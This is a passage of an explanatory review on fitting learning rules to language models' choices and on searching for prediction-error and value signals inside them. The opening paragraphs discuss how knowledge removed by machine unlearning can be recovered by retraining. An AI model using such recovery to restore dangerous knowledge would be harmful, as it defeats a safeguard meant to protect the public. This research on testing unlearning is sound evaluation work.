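The difference between losing a memory and losing access to it matters when developers want a model to forget. Machine unlearning changes a model's weights, through additional training or other means, to try to remove particular knowledge, such as private information or dangerous technical details. Even if the model then fails to answer questions about it, the knowledge may still be in the weights, and someone with access to them could recover it by retraining the model.

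Relearning has therefore become a standard test of unlearning. Zhou cites several studies that use it, including Deeb and Roger (2024) and Hu and colleagues (2025), and notes that some forms of unlearning are easier to reverse than others. A fair test needs a comparison like those in the savings experiments, because a capable model might learn the material quickly even if it had never seen it. Lee and colleagues (2025) matched the behaviour of a model that had once had a capability to that of a model never exposed to it, then compared how fast each learned the capability. The first model was still faster, so matching behaviour had not removed everything it had learned.

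Another way to separate recovery from new learning is to retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them. If the facts left out of retraining return, the model can't have learned them from the retraining. If they don't return, the result is harder to interpret, because a different prompt or longer retraining might still recover them. Developers also can't easily predict which facts will return. Zhou cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which signs of knowledge inside a model predicted how much different models would recover, but did not reliably identify which facts would return.

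## Fitting conditioning models to what language models do

Psychologists can't observe a person's learning rule directly, so they record a long series of choices and calculate which rule would have made those choices most likely. Researchers now do the same with language models, treating the whole model as a participant in an experiment. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the fitted rules describe in-context learning.

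### From choices to learning rates

The usual task is a two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. Two machines pay out with probabilities that the player can discover only by playing. When the player is a language model, the researcher's program gives it a list of every earlier choice and its payout, then prompts it for the next choice. The program adds the result to the list and prompts the model again, often for about 100 rounds.

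The simplest candidate rule is the Rescorla–Wagner model with one cue per trial. It keeps a value V for each machine and, after a payout r, changes the chosen machine's value by α(r − V). A second equation turns values into choices. If d is the value of machine A minus the value of machine B, then

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵝᵈ)

The constant β, called the inverse temperature, sets how consistently the learner picks the machine with the higher value. If A has a value of 0.6 and the other machine has a value of 0.4, the probability of choosing A is 73% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 20.

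To fit the rule, a program works through the record of choices, calculates the probability of each choice the participant made, and multiplies these probabilities together. It then searches for the α and β that make this product, called the likelihood, as large as possible. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) describes current methods for this search as either very slow or difficult to implement and debug.

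A rule with more parameters nearly always fits better, even if the extra ones describe only noise. Researchers therefore compare rules with a score that penalises parameters, most often the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln N − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, N the number of choices and L the likelihood. Lower scores are better. With 96 choices, an extra parameter lowers the score only if it makes the recorded choices more than √96, or about 9.8, times as probable. Researchers then read the fitted parameters of the rule with the lowest score as a description of how the participant learns.

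### Good surprises and bad surprises

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*. They wanted to know whether Claude learned equally from outcomes that were better and worse than expected. Their main candidate was a version of the Rescorla–Wagner model with a separate learning rate for each, α⁺ for better outcomes and α⁻ for worse ones. If the two rates are equal, this version reduces to the ordinary model.

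The tasks were copied from experiments on people and presented to Claude as visits to casinos. In the first task, Claude visited four casinos 24 times each and saw only the payout of the machine it had chosen. In the second, some prompts also reported what the other machine would have paid. In the third, some of the visits listed in the prompt were by "someone else", whose winnings did not count toward Claude's total.

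| Task | Runs | Fitted learning rates for Claude 1.3 | Human pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of own choice only | 50 | 0.87 after good surprises, 0.10 after bad ones | Same direction, smaller difference |
| Outcomes of both machines | 24 | Chosen machine: higher after good surprises. Unchosen machine: higher after bad ones | Same reversal |
| Own choices mixed with someone else's | 24 | Own choices: 0.35 and 0.08. Someone else's: a single rate | Same pattern |

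In the first task, the two-rate model had an average posterior probability of 0.93 compared with the ordinary model. The calculation used the models' BIC scores and equal prior probabilities.

Such unequal rates make a learner slow to abandon a machine that has paid out once. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and both machines start at 0.5. With Claude's fitted rates, one win raises the chosen machine's value to 0.935, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring that value below the untried machine's. With equal rates, one loss is enough whatever the rate α, because a win followed by a loss leaves the value at 0.5(1 − α²), which is below 0.5.

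The reversal for unchosen machines suggests a simpler description, because a good result for the chosen machine and a bad result for the other one both confirm the choice. Schubert and colleagues tried a model with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming ones, and it fitted the second task better than the model with four rates. Psychologists call this tendency to learn more from confirming outcomes confirmation bias.

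The evidence that the asymmetry disappears when someone else chooses is weaker, and a small asymmetry could have gone undetected. A model with a single learning rate for the other player's outcomes beat a model with two, with an average posterior probability of 0.77. With 240 free choices (six blocks of 40), the penalty for the extra parameter would by itself have given the simpler model a probability of about 0.94 if the second rate had not improved the fit at all. The average was lower than that because separate rates did improve the fit in some runs, though on average too little to justify the extra parameter.

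The rates also varied between tasks. The rate for good surprises was 0.87 in the first task and 0.35 in the third, even though Claude was learning from its own choices in both.

### Value relative to the alternative

People often judge a payout by comparing it with the alternative available at the time. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested for this in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral, using five bandit tasks from earlier research on people. In each task, the models first learned about slot machines in fixed groups, mostly pairs, and saw the payouts of every machine in the group. They then chose between machines in new combinations, without feedback.

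In one task, the four pairs of machines paid averages of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Given a choice between the $18 and $21 machines, a learner that stores amounts will choose the $21 machine, while a learner that stores only which machine did better in its pair will choose the $18 machine. Hayes and colleagues found that the language models chose the option with the higher relative value in 72.1% of the new choices, and in 92.6% when the prompt stated after each round which machine had paid more. A player who always chose the machine with the higher average payout would do so in 62.5%.

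The models exceeded the rate of a perfect player in two of the five tasks with the plain prompt and in four with the explicit comparisons. The comparisons raised accuracy during learning from 74.6% to 81.5% but lowered it in the later test from 77.1% to 73.4%. People show a similar trade-off. In another task, the models favoured machines that usually paid slightly more than the machine they were paired with but paid less on average.

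Hayes and colleagues added this tendency to the learning model. Before the update, they replaced each payout with a mixture

(1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value scales the payout from 0 (the lowest payout so far) to 1 (the highest). The relative value does the same using only the payouts in the current round, so in a pair the better outcome scores 1 and the worse scores 0. In the task above, payouts ranged from about $12 to $39, so $18 has an absolute value of 0.22 and $21 has an absolute value of 0.33. The $18 machine has the higher combined value once ω exceeds 0.1. The average fitted ω was 0.131 with the plain prompt and 0.264 with the comparisons, so a small relative component is enough to produce wrong choices.

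The fits also repeated Schubert and colleagues' result in four more language models. With the plain prompt, the average learning rate was 0.483 for confirming outcomes and 0.166 for disconfirming ones, and the comparisons changed these figures little. But Hayes and colleagues found that a learning model with unequal rates and no relative values still reproduced some of the relative value bias. Unequal rates make a learner repeat its earlier choices, and those choices were usually the better machine in each pair. The version with relative values matched the size of the bias better.

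The bias does not seem to come only from training a model to be a helpful assistant. Gemma-7b, which had no such training, chose the option with the higher relative value in 61% of cases with the plain prompt, close to a perfect player's rate, but in 91% when the prompt included the comparisons. Relative value predicted the activity of 3% of the units in its last layer with the plain prompt and 72% with the comparisons. Stating the comparisons in the prompt could easily cause this increase, so the measurement doesn't show that the model calculates relative values by itself.

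The bias also depends on what the model writes before it chooses. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, instructing GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 to estimate the expected payouts before choosing almost eliminated the bias. A similar instruction reduced the bias in people but did not remove it. The fitted ω therefore describes a model answering immediately under a particular prompt.

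### Tests on newer models

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a two-armed bandit task. The models chose between Planet X and Planet Y for 100 rounds, with 200 runs for each condition. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, people in an earlier study split their choices almost evenly, but the language models almost always began with X and then tended to stay with one planet. At the most predictable output settings, one planet received at least 80% of the choices in at least 90% of runs. After a loss, DeepSeek and Gemini switched only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

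When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models chose X in at least 95% of rounds at the same settings. This may reflect learning, but the models also tended to pick X first, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done if Y had been the better planet.

Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model with a single learning rate. Typical learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 when the planets were equally good and between 0.17 and 0.33 when they were not. In nearly every condition, the fitted inverse temperature was almost exactly 5, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. They interpret this as showing that the choices really were rigid, but later leave open whether the fitted model is wrong.

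A short calculation suggests that the conditioning model is at least incomplete. If a learner stays with a planet that pays 25% of the time, its estimate of that planet's value settles around 0.25, and its estimate for the other planet can't be below zero. With an inverse temperature of 5, the chance of staying is then at most 1/(1 + e⁻¹·²⁵), or 78%, so the fitted model would switch in more than a fifth of rounds. The language models switched far less often. The learning rates are also hard to interpret, because the program optimized them while the inverse temperature was stuck at its limit.

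This study does not test the asymmetry either, because it used the same learning rate for good and bad surprises. Unequal rates would produce strong persistence, but so would a habit of repeating the last answer. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared five newer systems with people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn which decks of cards are profitable. The systems shifted toward the good decks faster, with slopes from 0.47 to 1.03 against 0.37 for people, but learning can be fast whether or not the two rates are equal.

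*Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports "confirmation bias", but it uses the term for a model's choice of which evidence to look for when testing a rule. Schubert and colleagues measured how much each outcome changed later choices, so the newer study does not repeat their experiment. The unequal learning rates are well supported for models available by early 2024, but these later studies do not establish whether the difference persists in models from 2025 and 2026.

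### Why a good fit does not identify the algorithm

Even a perfect fit would leave the learning procedure uncertain, because different procedures can be the same equation in different forms. Consider a Bayesian learner, which starts by treating every payout probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and revises this belief after each outcome. After n plays with s wins, its best estimate of the payout probability is

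V = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

If the next outcome is r, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the new estimate is (s + r + 1)/(n + 3). Since s + 1 equals (n + 2)V, this can also be written as

V(new) = V + (r − V)/(n + 3)

Although the learner only counts wins and plays, its estimate follows a prediction-error update exactly, with a learning rate of 1/3 on the first trial, 1/4 on the second and 1/12 on the tenth. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) derive a similar equivalence for a symmetric two-armed bandit, where both the Bayesian estimate and the resulting decisions follow a Rescorla–Wagner update with a changing learning rate.

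A language model could produce such behaviour by counting the outcomes, which are all listed in the prompt, without storing a running value or calculating an error. So even if a prediction-error equation fits the model's choices, that is no evidence that it calculates prediction errors.

An experiment can still distinguish a fixed-rate learner from a Bayesian learner that counts wins and losses, if it includes the right sequences. Suppose one machine gives five wins followed by five losses, and another gives five losses followed by five wins. The Bayesian learner ends with an estimate of 0.5 for both, because only the totals matter. A learner with a fixed rate of 0.2 that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.27 for the first and 0.73 for the second. In a task where each machine's payout probability stays constant, such sequences are rare, and the two learners often make the same choices.

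A control experiment by Schubert and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They trained small transformers on bandit tasks with payout probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, until the networks could learn a new task from their input alone. This training should bring a network close to the best Bayesian strategy. The two-rate model again fitted these networks better than the ordinary one, with a higher learning rate for outcomes that were better than expected. Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks.

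But an exact Bayesian learner in these tasks corrects its estimate by the same fraction of the error, 1/(n + 3), whether the outcome is better or worse than expected. If the trained networks are close to Bayesian, some of the fitted asymmetry must come from how they choose between machines rather than from how they revise their estimates. The experiment shows that the two-rate model is a good summary of successful play, which is a weaker claim than that the networks revise their estimates at two different rates. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process might explain the pattern of rates.

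An obvious candidate is a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of its outcome. A model without a term for repetition can explain this behaviour only by keeping the chosen machine's value high after losses, which requires a high α⁺ and a low α⁻. Schubert and colleagues' models had no such term. Hayes and colleagues allowed for a preference for the first machine listed in the prompt, and found one. However, none of their eight candidate models had a repetition term or was a Bayesian learner.

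Two checks can show how far to trust a fit, and Ostwald and colleagues used both on their own models. In the first, parameter recovery, researchers choose parameter values, simulate a learner with those values on the same task, and fit the model to the simulated choices to see whether it recovers the original values. It often fails to. If the learner's estimates for all options start at zero, its preference after a first win depends only on the learning rate α multiplied by β. A learner with α = 0.1 and β = 5 is then just as likely to repeat its choice as one with α = 0.5 and β = 1. Later trials can separate α from β, but only if the learner switches often enough. When a language model chooses the same planet 100 times, a wide range of learning rates fits its choices almost equally well.

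Model recovery applies the same idea to whole rules. Researchers simulate choices from each candidate, fit all the candidates to every set of simulated choices, and count how often the comparison picks the one that produced the data. To test the asymmetry, they would include a learner that has equal learning rates and tends to repeat its choices, and count how often the comparison wrongly favored a rule with two different rates. If this happened often, Claude's fitted rates of 0.87 and 0.10 would be weak evidence about how it learns from surprises.

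Both checks cover only the rules that researchers have thought to include, and a language model may use a procedure that resembles none of them. This is one reason why researchers who fitted Q-learning (a related reward-learning rule) to Llama's choices then looked for Q-learning's error signal inside the network.

### Applying the model to mixed passages

Bandit studies at least keep the main features of a learning experiment, with a series of trials and an outcome after each. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescorla-Wagner Steering of LLMs for Undesired Behaviors over Disproportionate Inappropriate Context*, use the Rescorla–Wagner model more loosely. They study how a language model answers a question using retrieved passages, some sound and some not. Anyone who connects a chatbot to web search faces this problem.

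Their test set contains 7,607 questions and 45,385 passages. The bad passages come from existing collections of fake news, hate speech, false factual statements and personal data. GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers, and three annotators checked a sample of 100 from each category. GPT-4o also graded most of the answers. Response quality is the average of two grades, one for agreement with the reference answer and one for freedom from the bad material. *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports that adding one fake news item to twenty accurate passages lowered GPT-4o's own response quality by 23%.

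To explain such drops, Wang, Liu and colleagues treat each type of passage as a cue. Its strength V is the probability that the language model bases its answer on that type. They write the change in strength from one more passage of that type as

ΔV = αβ(λ − V − γR)

where R is the total strength of the other types and β is again a learning constant, as in the original model. When γ is 1, this is the standard Rescorla–Wagner equation. They then assume that the strengths add up to 1, because they are probabilities, and set λ to 1 as well. R is therefore 1 − V, and substituting it gives

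ΔV = αβ(1 − γ)(1 − V)

The preprint mistakenly divides by 1 − γ here instead of multiplying. The fitted curve keeps its shape because the combined coefficient is estimated from data, and for γ between 0 and 1 both versions predict that a type gains more when its share is small. But the mistake reverses the effect of γ. In the printed equation, stronger competition from other passages makes each new passage more influential, and the change becomes infinite when γ is 1, where the correct algebra gives zero.

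The more serious problem for the analogy is that the standard model's error is always zero if the strengths must always add up to λ, so the model can never predict a change. Wang, Liu and colleagues predict one only by setting γ below 1, which counts the other cues at less than their full strength. If γ is 0, each cue has its own error, as in Hull's older theory. Their prediction therefore depends on weakening the shared error, which is the part of the Rescorla–Wagner model that explains blocking.

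When one type of passage gains strength, the equations also reduce the rest in proportion, whereas the original model leaves the strength of an absent cue unchanged. The language model isn't learning from one passage to the next, either. Each point on the curve comes from a separate prompt with a different mixture. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is approximate and that conditioning is repeated learning, while the language model performs a single act of inference.

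### What the curve tests

With the coefficient fixed, their equation describes a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Many processes produce such a curve. For example, a program that picks one of n passages at random and repeats it has no learning rule, yet adding a passage of a given type raises the chance of picking that type by (1 − V)/(n + 1), where V is the type's current share of the passages. As in their equation, the increase is larger when V is small.

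Wang, Liu and colleagues' main experiments kept the total at 20 passages and replaced good ones with bad ones. Picking passages at random would produce a straight line here, so a steep early drop does need an explanation. The grading may explain part of the drop, because a language model that used a little of every passage would include bad material as soon as the first bad passage appeared, and would lose marks for it, even if it gave that passage no special weight.

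The evidence for the curve is that its predictions visually match the responses of three language models. The researchers estimated the coefficients by regression on responses to a separate set of prompts, so the curve was not fitted to the same points it was tested on. But they did not compare it with any alternative, and their other results vary considerably in shape. The table shows scores out of 100 as the share of bad material in the prompt rises.

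| Model and task | 0% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, questions | 74.1 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 55.2 | 54.3 | 47.8 |
| Phi-2, questions | 72.1 | 66.0 | 63.7 | 64.2 | 63.3 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.2, questions | 74.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, code | 100 | 90 | 78 | 65 | 58 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, code | 97 | 95 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 76 |
| Qwen2 after RW-Steering, questions | 77.6 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.2 |

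Llama 3.2 follows the predicted shape well. Qwen2 and Phi-2 drop early, level off, then drop again when almost everything in the prompt is bad. Wang, Liu and colleagues say that the two code models also show the predicted pattern, with performance stabilising once errors dominate. But GPT-3.5-Turbo does not show this pattern, since it loses 27 points as the share of faulty code rises from 0% to 45% and another 35 as it rises to 95%.

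These experiments do show that a small amount of bad material can cause much of the damage, at least for the three small models answering questions. This matters to anyone building a search-based assistant, and it does not depend on the Rescorla–Wagner model. A better test of the Rescorla–Wagner model would look for competition between cues. For instance, it could check whether a passage has less influence when another passage in the prompt already supports the same answer, and whether the reduction matches the one calculated from the shared error.

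### Whether the fine-tuning gain supports the model

Wang, Liu and colleagues also developed a remedy, RW-Steering, which fine-tunes a language model to label each passage as appropriate or inappropriate before it answers. The labels and the answer form a single training text. The model also trains on extra examples that contain at most three bad passages in varying positions. The best model's response quality rose by an average of 39.8% across the mixtures. The printed scores for individual models, averaged over 20 mixtures, rose by about 36% for Qwen2, 23% for Phi-2 and 11% for Llama 3.2.

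Removing the passages the model had labelled as bad helped Qwen2 much less than RW-Steering did, and left its score at 55.5 when 95% of the material was bad. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed mixture worked about as well as RW-Steering when the test used the same mixture, but when the mixture changed, it could make a model worse than it was before fine-tuning.

RW-Steering does not depend on the Rescorla–Wagner model being correct. It trains with the usual next-token loss and doesn't use associative strengths, λ or a prediction error shared between passages. The Rescorla–Wagner model served as a reason to train more on small amounts of bad material, but the measured drop at 5% would have been reason enough. Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning became more reliable when the training examples covered the full range of mixtures, from 0% to 95%, so some of RW-Steering's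 advantage may come from training on varied mixtures.

The size of the gain also depends on the grader. Human raters checked 100 samples from the Gemma 2 model in the experiment with fixed mixtures. RW-Steering raised response quality from 61.4 to 79.7 by GPT-4o's grades and from 67.4 to 75.2 by the human grades, a gain less than half as large. Most of the difference came from the untrained model's answers, in which people found much less bad material than GPT-4o did.

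## Looking for prediction errors inside language models

A learning rule can fit a language model's choices without describing how the model produces them. Some researchers have therefore looked for prediction errors inside language models. Neuroscientists began a similar search in animals in the 1990s, and their experiments show how much evidence is needed to claim that a system computes prediction errors.

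### The evidence from dopamine neurons

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997) compared the temporal-difference (TD) error with recordings from neurons deep in monkeys' brains that release dopamine. At first, these neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, they fired at the cue instead of the juice. If no juice then came, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. The TD error follows the same pattern, as in the earlier example with the light, the tone and the click.

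These recordings did not show whether the response to a cue depends on prediction error or only on how often reward has followed the cue. Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz (2001) used blocking to test this. Monkeys saw one new picture beside a picture that already predicted juice, and another new picture beside one that did not. Juice followed both pairs, so each new picture came before juice equally often, but the juice was a surprise only after the second pair. When the monkeys later saw each new picture alone, their dopamine neurons responded much more weakly to the first.

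Recordings of dopamine neurons can't show that their firing causes learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested this in rats by using light to activate the neurons when the expected reward arrived in a blocking experiment. The stimulation took the place of the missing prediction error, and the rats learned about the cue that would normally have been blocked. They showed this learning in a later test without stimulation.

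Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine signals. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to find what tends to precede it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. They tested this theory against TD learning in mice, and the results favoured their theory. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) replied with an experiment in which mice received extra rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the original cue fell when these rewards came without a cue, but not when a different cue preceded them. A TD model could explain both results if it treated the time between trials as a state with its own value, but Jeong and colleagues' model could not. TD theory therefore makes definite predictions only once researchers specify the states, including when they apply it to a language model.

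### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues searched for TD errors in Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Llama processes each token in a series of 80 blocks, each of which adds to a vector of 8,192 numbers called the residual stream. Comparing each of these numbers with the TD error would produce many matches by chance. It could also miss the signal, because networks often spread one concept over many numbers and use one number for several concepts.

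A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few simpler patterns, called features. Its first layer calculates how active each of thousands of features is and sets negative activities to zero. Its second layer multiplies each feature's fixed pattern by its activity and adds up the results. Training adjusts both layers to minimise

(squared difference between the original vector and the sum) + β × (total activity)²

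The second term penalises activity, so training favours descriptions in which most features are at zero. A researcher might then describe a vector as 3 times one pattern plus 0.5 times another. To switch off a feature, the researcher sets its activity to zero, rebuilds the vector, and continues the model's computation from there.

Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for every block and task, and each ended up with only a few dozen active features. The autoencoders were trained only on activity from these tasks, so the features may not correspond to anything Llama uses when processing ordinary text.

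### Llama learns a two-step task

In the first task, Llama chose left or right and arrived at either an apple or an orange, which earned no points. It then chose left or right again and received points that depended on both choices. To do well, it had to learn which first choice led toward the larger reward. The experiment had 100 runs of 30 episodes each. In the first seven episodes of each run, the experimenters' program made the choices at random. Llama scored well above chance and often found the best route. A smaller version with 8 billion weights scored close to chance.

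The researchers fitted several rules to Llama's choices. In Q-learning, each action in each state has its own value, Q, and the error is

r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(action just taken)

They compared Q-learning with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a "myopic" version that ignores future reward (γ = 0). They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729 and the myopic version 2,864. Q-learning's advantage was consistent across runs (p = 0.001).

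Llama took later rewards into account, but the Q-learning model's advantage over the myopic rule was small per choice. The two rules assign the same values to second choices, because no further state follows them. They differ at the first choice, where the immediate reward is always zero, so the myopic rule learns nothing and gives both options a probability of 50%. If the rules predict second choices equally well, the whole difference of 135 comes from the 2,300 first choices Llama made after the random episodes. Spread over those choices, the difference means that the Q-learning model typically gave the option Llama chose a probability of about 0.53, compared with 0.50 under the myopic rule.

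A rule based on repeating earlier choices scored 5,745, worse than guessing. A repetition rule with an adjustable strength could not score worse than guessing, because fitting could set its strength to zero. This comparison therefore does not show that repetition is unimportant. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model in future work.

### A feature that resembles the TD error

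The researchers also ran versions of the task in which the rewards or routes changed halfway through, to produce more surprises. They then correlated each feature's activity with the TD error of the fitted Q-learning model. The best match was a feature in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. Its activity jumped when Llama received an unexpected reward or reached an unexpected fruit.

A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature and the TD error share about a third of their variance. The correlation is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest among many features in 80 blocks. The researchers also averaged the TD error over the last four transitions, and they chose four partly because it gave a good match with Llama's internal activity.

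A feature that ignores expectations could also reach this correlation. Suppose that the error's two parts, the outcome (a reward or the value of the next state) and the expectation, vary equally and have a correlation ρ with each other. A feature that follows only the outcome then has a correlation with the error of

√((1 − ρ)/2)

If ρ is 1/3, this is 0.58. Researchers therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether the feature represents a prediction error or just how good the latest outcome was. To distinguish the two, they would need to test whether the feature's activity falls when the expectation rises and the outcome stays the same.

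Next, Demircan and colleagues switched the feature off before every choice. Llama earned significantly fewer points, and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. As a control, they switched off the feature in the same block that had the lowest correlation with the TD error, which did not worsen the fit. They also multiplied the TD-like feature's activity by −10, which weakened the traces of Q-values and TD errors in later blocks.

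These results show that the feature affects Llama's choices, which the correlation could not show. But a control feature chosen for its low correlation may have had little influence on anything. A better control would change the residual stream by the same amount and carry other information about the task, such as which fruit is present. Multiplying by −10 also pushes the activity far outside its normal range, so we would expect some disruption in later blocks.

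### Predicting another learner's moves

In the second task, Llama read the records of 50 Q-learning programs as they learned to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid, and predicted each program's next move. Reaching the goal gave +1 point, and every other step gave −1. Llama's predictions improved as the record grew longer and were better with the true rewards than with random ones. Four features from block 40 onward each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the program's TD error. Switching off all four made Llama's predictions significantly worse, while switching off control features barely changed them.

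A reviewer suggested a simpler explanation, in which Llama finds the most successful earlier episode and repeats what the program did there. On the 5 × 5 grid, this look-up rule made much the same predictions as Llama. When the researchers then used a 7 × 7 grid with a random starting point in each episode, the look-up rule stayed near chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves. Llama's features also correlated more strongly with Q-values than with the values from the look-up rule, especially on the larger grid.

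This rules out one simple alternative, but another control experiment counts against pure Q-learning. Removing the rewards from the record reduced the accuracy of Llama's later predictions more than reversing the sign of every reward did. Q-learning would show the opposite pattern, because without rewards it would have no preference between moves, but with reversed rewards it would learn to avoid the goal and predict the wrong moves. Llama's predictions must therefore depend partly on something else, such as recurring patterns in the moves.

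### Learning a network of words without rewards

The third task had no rewards. The researchers arranged 15 words in three groups of five, linked each word to four others, and gave Llama a random walk of 401 words along the links. The next word was always one of four, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. Llama reached 24.3%, and its internal activity came to reflect the three groups.

TD learning can also produce a map of such a network, called the successor representation. For each word, it gives the number of future visits to every other word, with later visits counting for less. If T is the table of probabilities for moving from one word to the next, the full map is

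M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where I counts the word where the walk starts. The strongest correlations of Llama's features were 0.62 with this map and 0.49 with T alone. For the error signals, they were 0.60 with the TD error used to learn the map and 0.18 with a measure of how surprising each step was under T. Switching off the feature that best matched the TD error, in block 64, reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where random guessing among the 15 words would give 6.7%. It also weakened the correlation with the map in later blocks. The correlation with the TD error recovered quickly, so this feature was not the only source of that information.

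The map is good evidence that Llama represents more than the next step, but weaker evidence of TD learning, because a system that counts transitions can calculate M from T without using an error. The match with the TD error may also have a simpler explanation. If the learner's map starts at zero, its error for a given word is initially 1 when that word appears and 0 otherwise, so a feature that only marks the current word would correlate with the error early in learning.

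Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, and the results for the grid and the word network closely resembled those for Llama. In the two-step task, both models performed worse than Llama and matched Q-learning less closely, but their features had similar correlations with the TD error. The correlations therefore appear in more than one model family, but they do not indicate how well a model learns the task.

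### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar signals in language models as they solved problems. Their "neurons" are single numbers in the residual stream, which they selected with a probe, a small network that learns to predict something from a model's internal activity.

The value probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The reward comes only at the end, and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training reduces the squared TD error at each step by changing the probe, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A successful probe therefore shows that the model's activity contains information about likely success, but not that the model learned that information from TD errors.

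The researchers then ranked the probe's inputs by the size of their weights and removed the least important ones. Predictions made before the model began its answer stayed about as accurate with less than 1% of the inputs. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a problem the model will solve higher than one it will not, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two sets of problems, the AUC of these early predictions averaged 0.67 with the best number of inputs. The length of the question alone gave 0.62, and did better than the probe for one of the models on both sets. Much of the early "value" signal may therefore be an estimate of how hard the question is. At the end of the answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

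To test whether these inputs affect the model's performance, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% in a single layer to zero in a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights. The model normally solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its score fell to 37.0% when they zeroed the top inputs in layer 2, 13.6% in layer 3, 29.4% in layer 4 and 1.2% in layer 5. Zeroing a random 1% never lowered the score by more than 1.8 percentage points.

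A random set is a weak control because a few numbers in the residual stream are often much larger than the rest, and a random sample may miss them. So the researchers also tested parts of the network that earlier studies had found to be unusually large or influential. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after each change in layer 2. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and ARC contains science questions.

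| What the researchers disabled | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2 | 93.0 | 82.2 |
| Massive activations (extremely large values) | 76.0 | 91.6 | 83.0 |
| Super weights (single weights with a large effect) | 74.6 | 91.2 | 80.4 |
| Rogue dimensions (numbers that dominate comparisons between vectors) | 65.8 | 81.6 | 79.8 |
| Attention sink (linked to tokens that draw unusual amounts of attention) | 73.2 | 93.0 | 81.6 |
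| Value neurons | 37.0 | 52.8 | 66.2 |

The value neurons clearly matter more than any of these sets. Xu and colleagues also compared the results with factual recall, and conclude from their interventions that the value neurons are specifically tied to reward signals. But comparisons between tasks need care, because general damage has more chances to cause an error in a long solution. If the damage spoils one step in 100, a one-step answer is still correct 99% of the time, but a solution that needs 100 correct steps succeeds only 37% of the time. The smaller fall on ARC could have a similar cause.

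The researchers acknowledge that large activations and the probe's stability across attempts at a problem remain possible confounds. The sets in the table do not rule out the first, because they don't match the value neurons in activation size. Replacing each activation with its average, instead of zero, would be a gentler test. Raising or lowering the predicted value within its normal range would be even more informative, because a value signal should change the model's confidence or its choice of method in a predictable direction.

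The neurons' positions were fairly consistent. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the top 1% of neurons before and after reinforcement learning had an overlap of 0.28 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set), compared with 0.005 expected by chance. The signal therefore seems to exist before a model receives rewards for correct answers.

To find "dopamine neurons", Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how the chance of success changes from one paragraph of a solution to the next. They estimated this chance by Monte Carlo sampling, continuing from the same point several times and counting the successes. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the average rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes across layers was 0.281 for changes larger than 0.3 and 0.152 for changes larger than 0.1. One neuron in a 14-billion-weight model peaked when a solution reached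 a key step and dipped when the solution went wrong.

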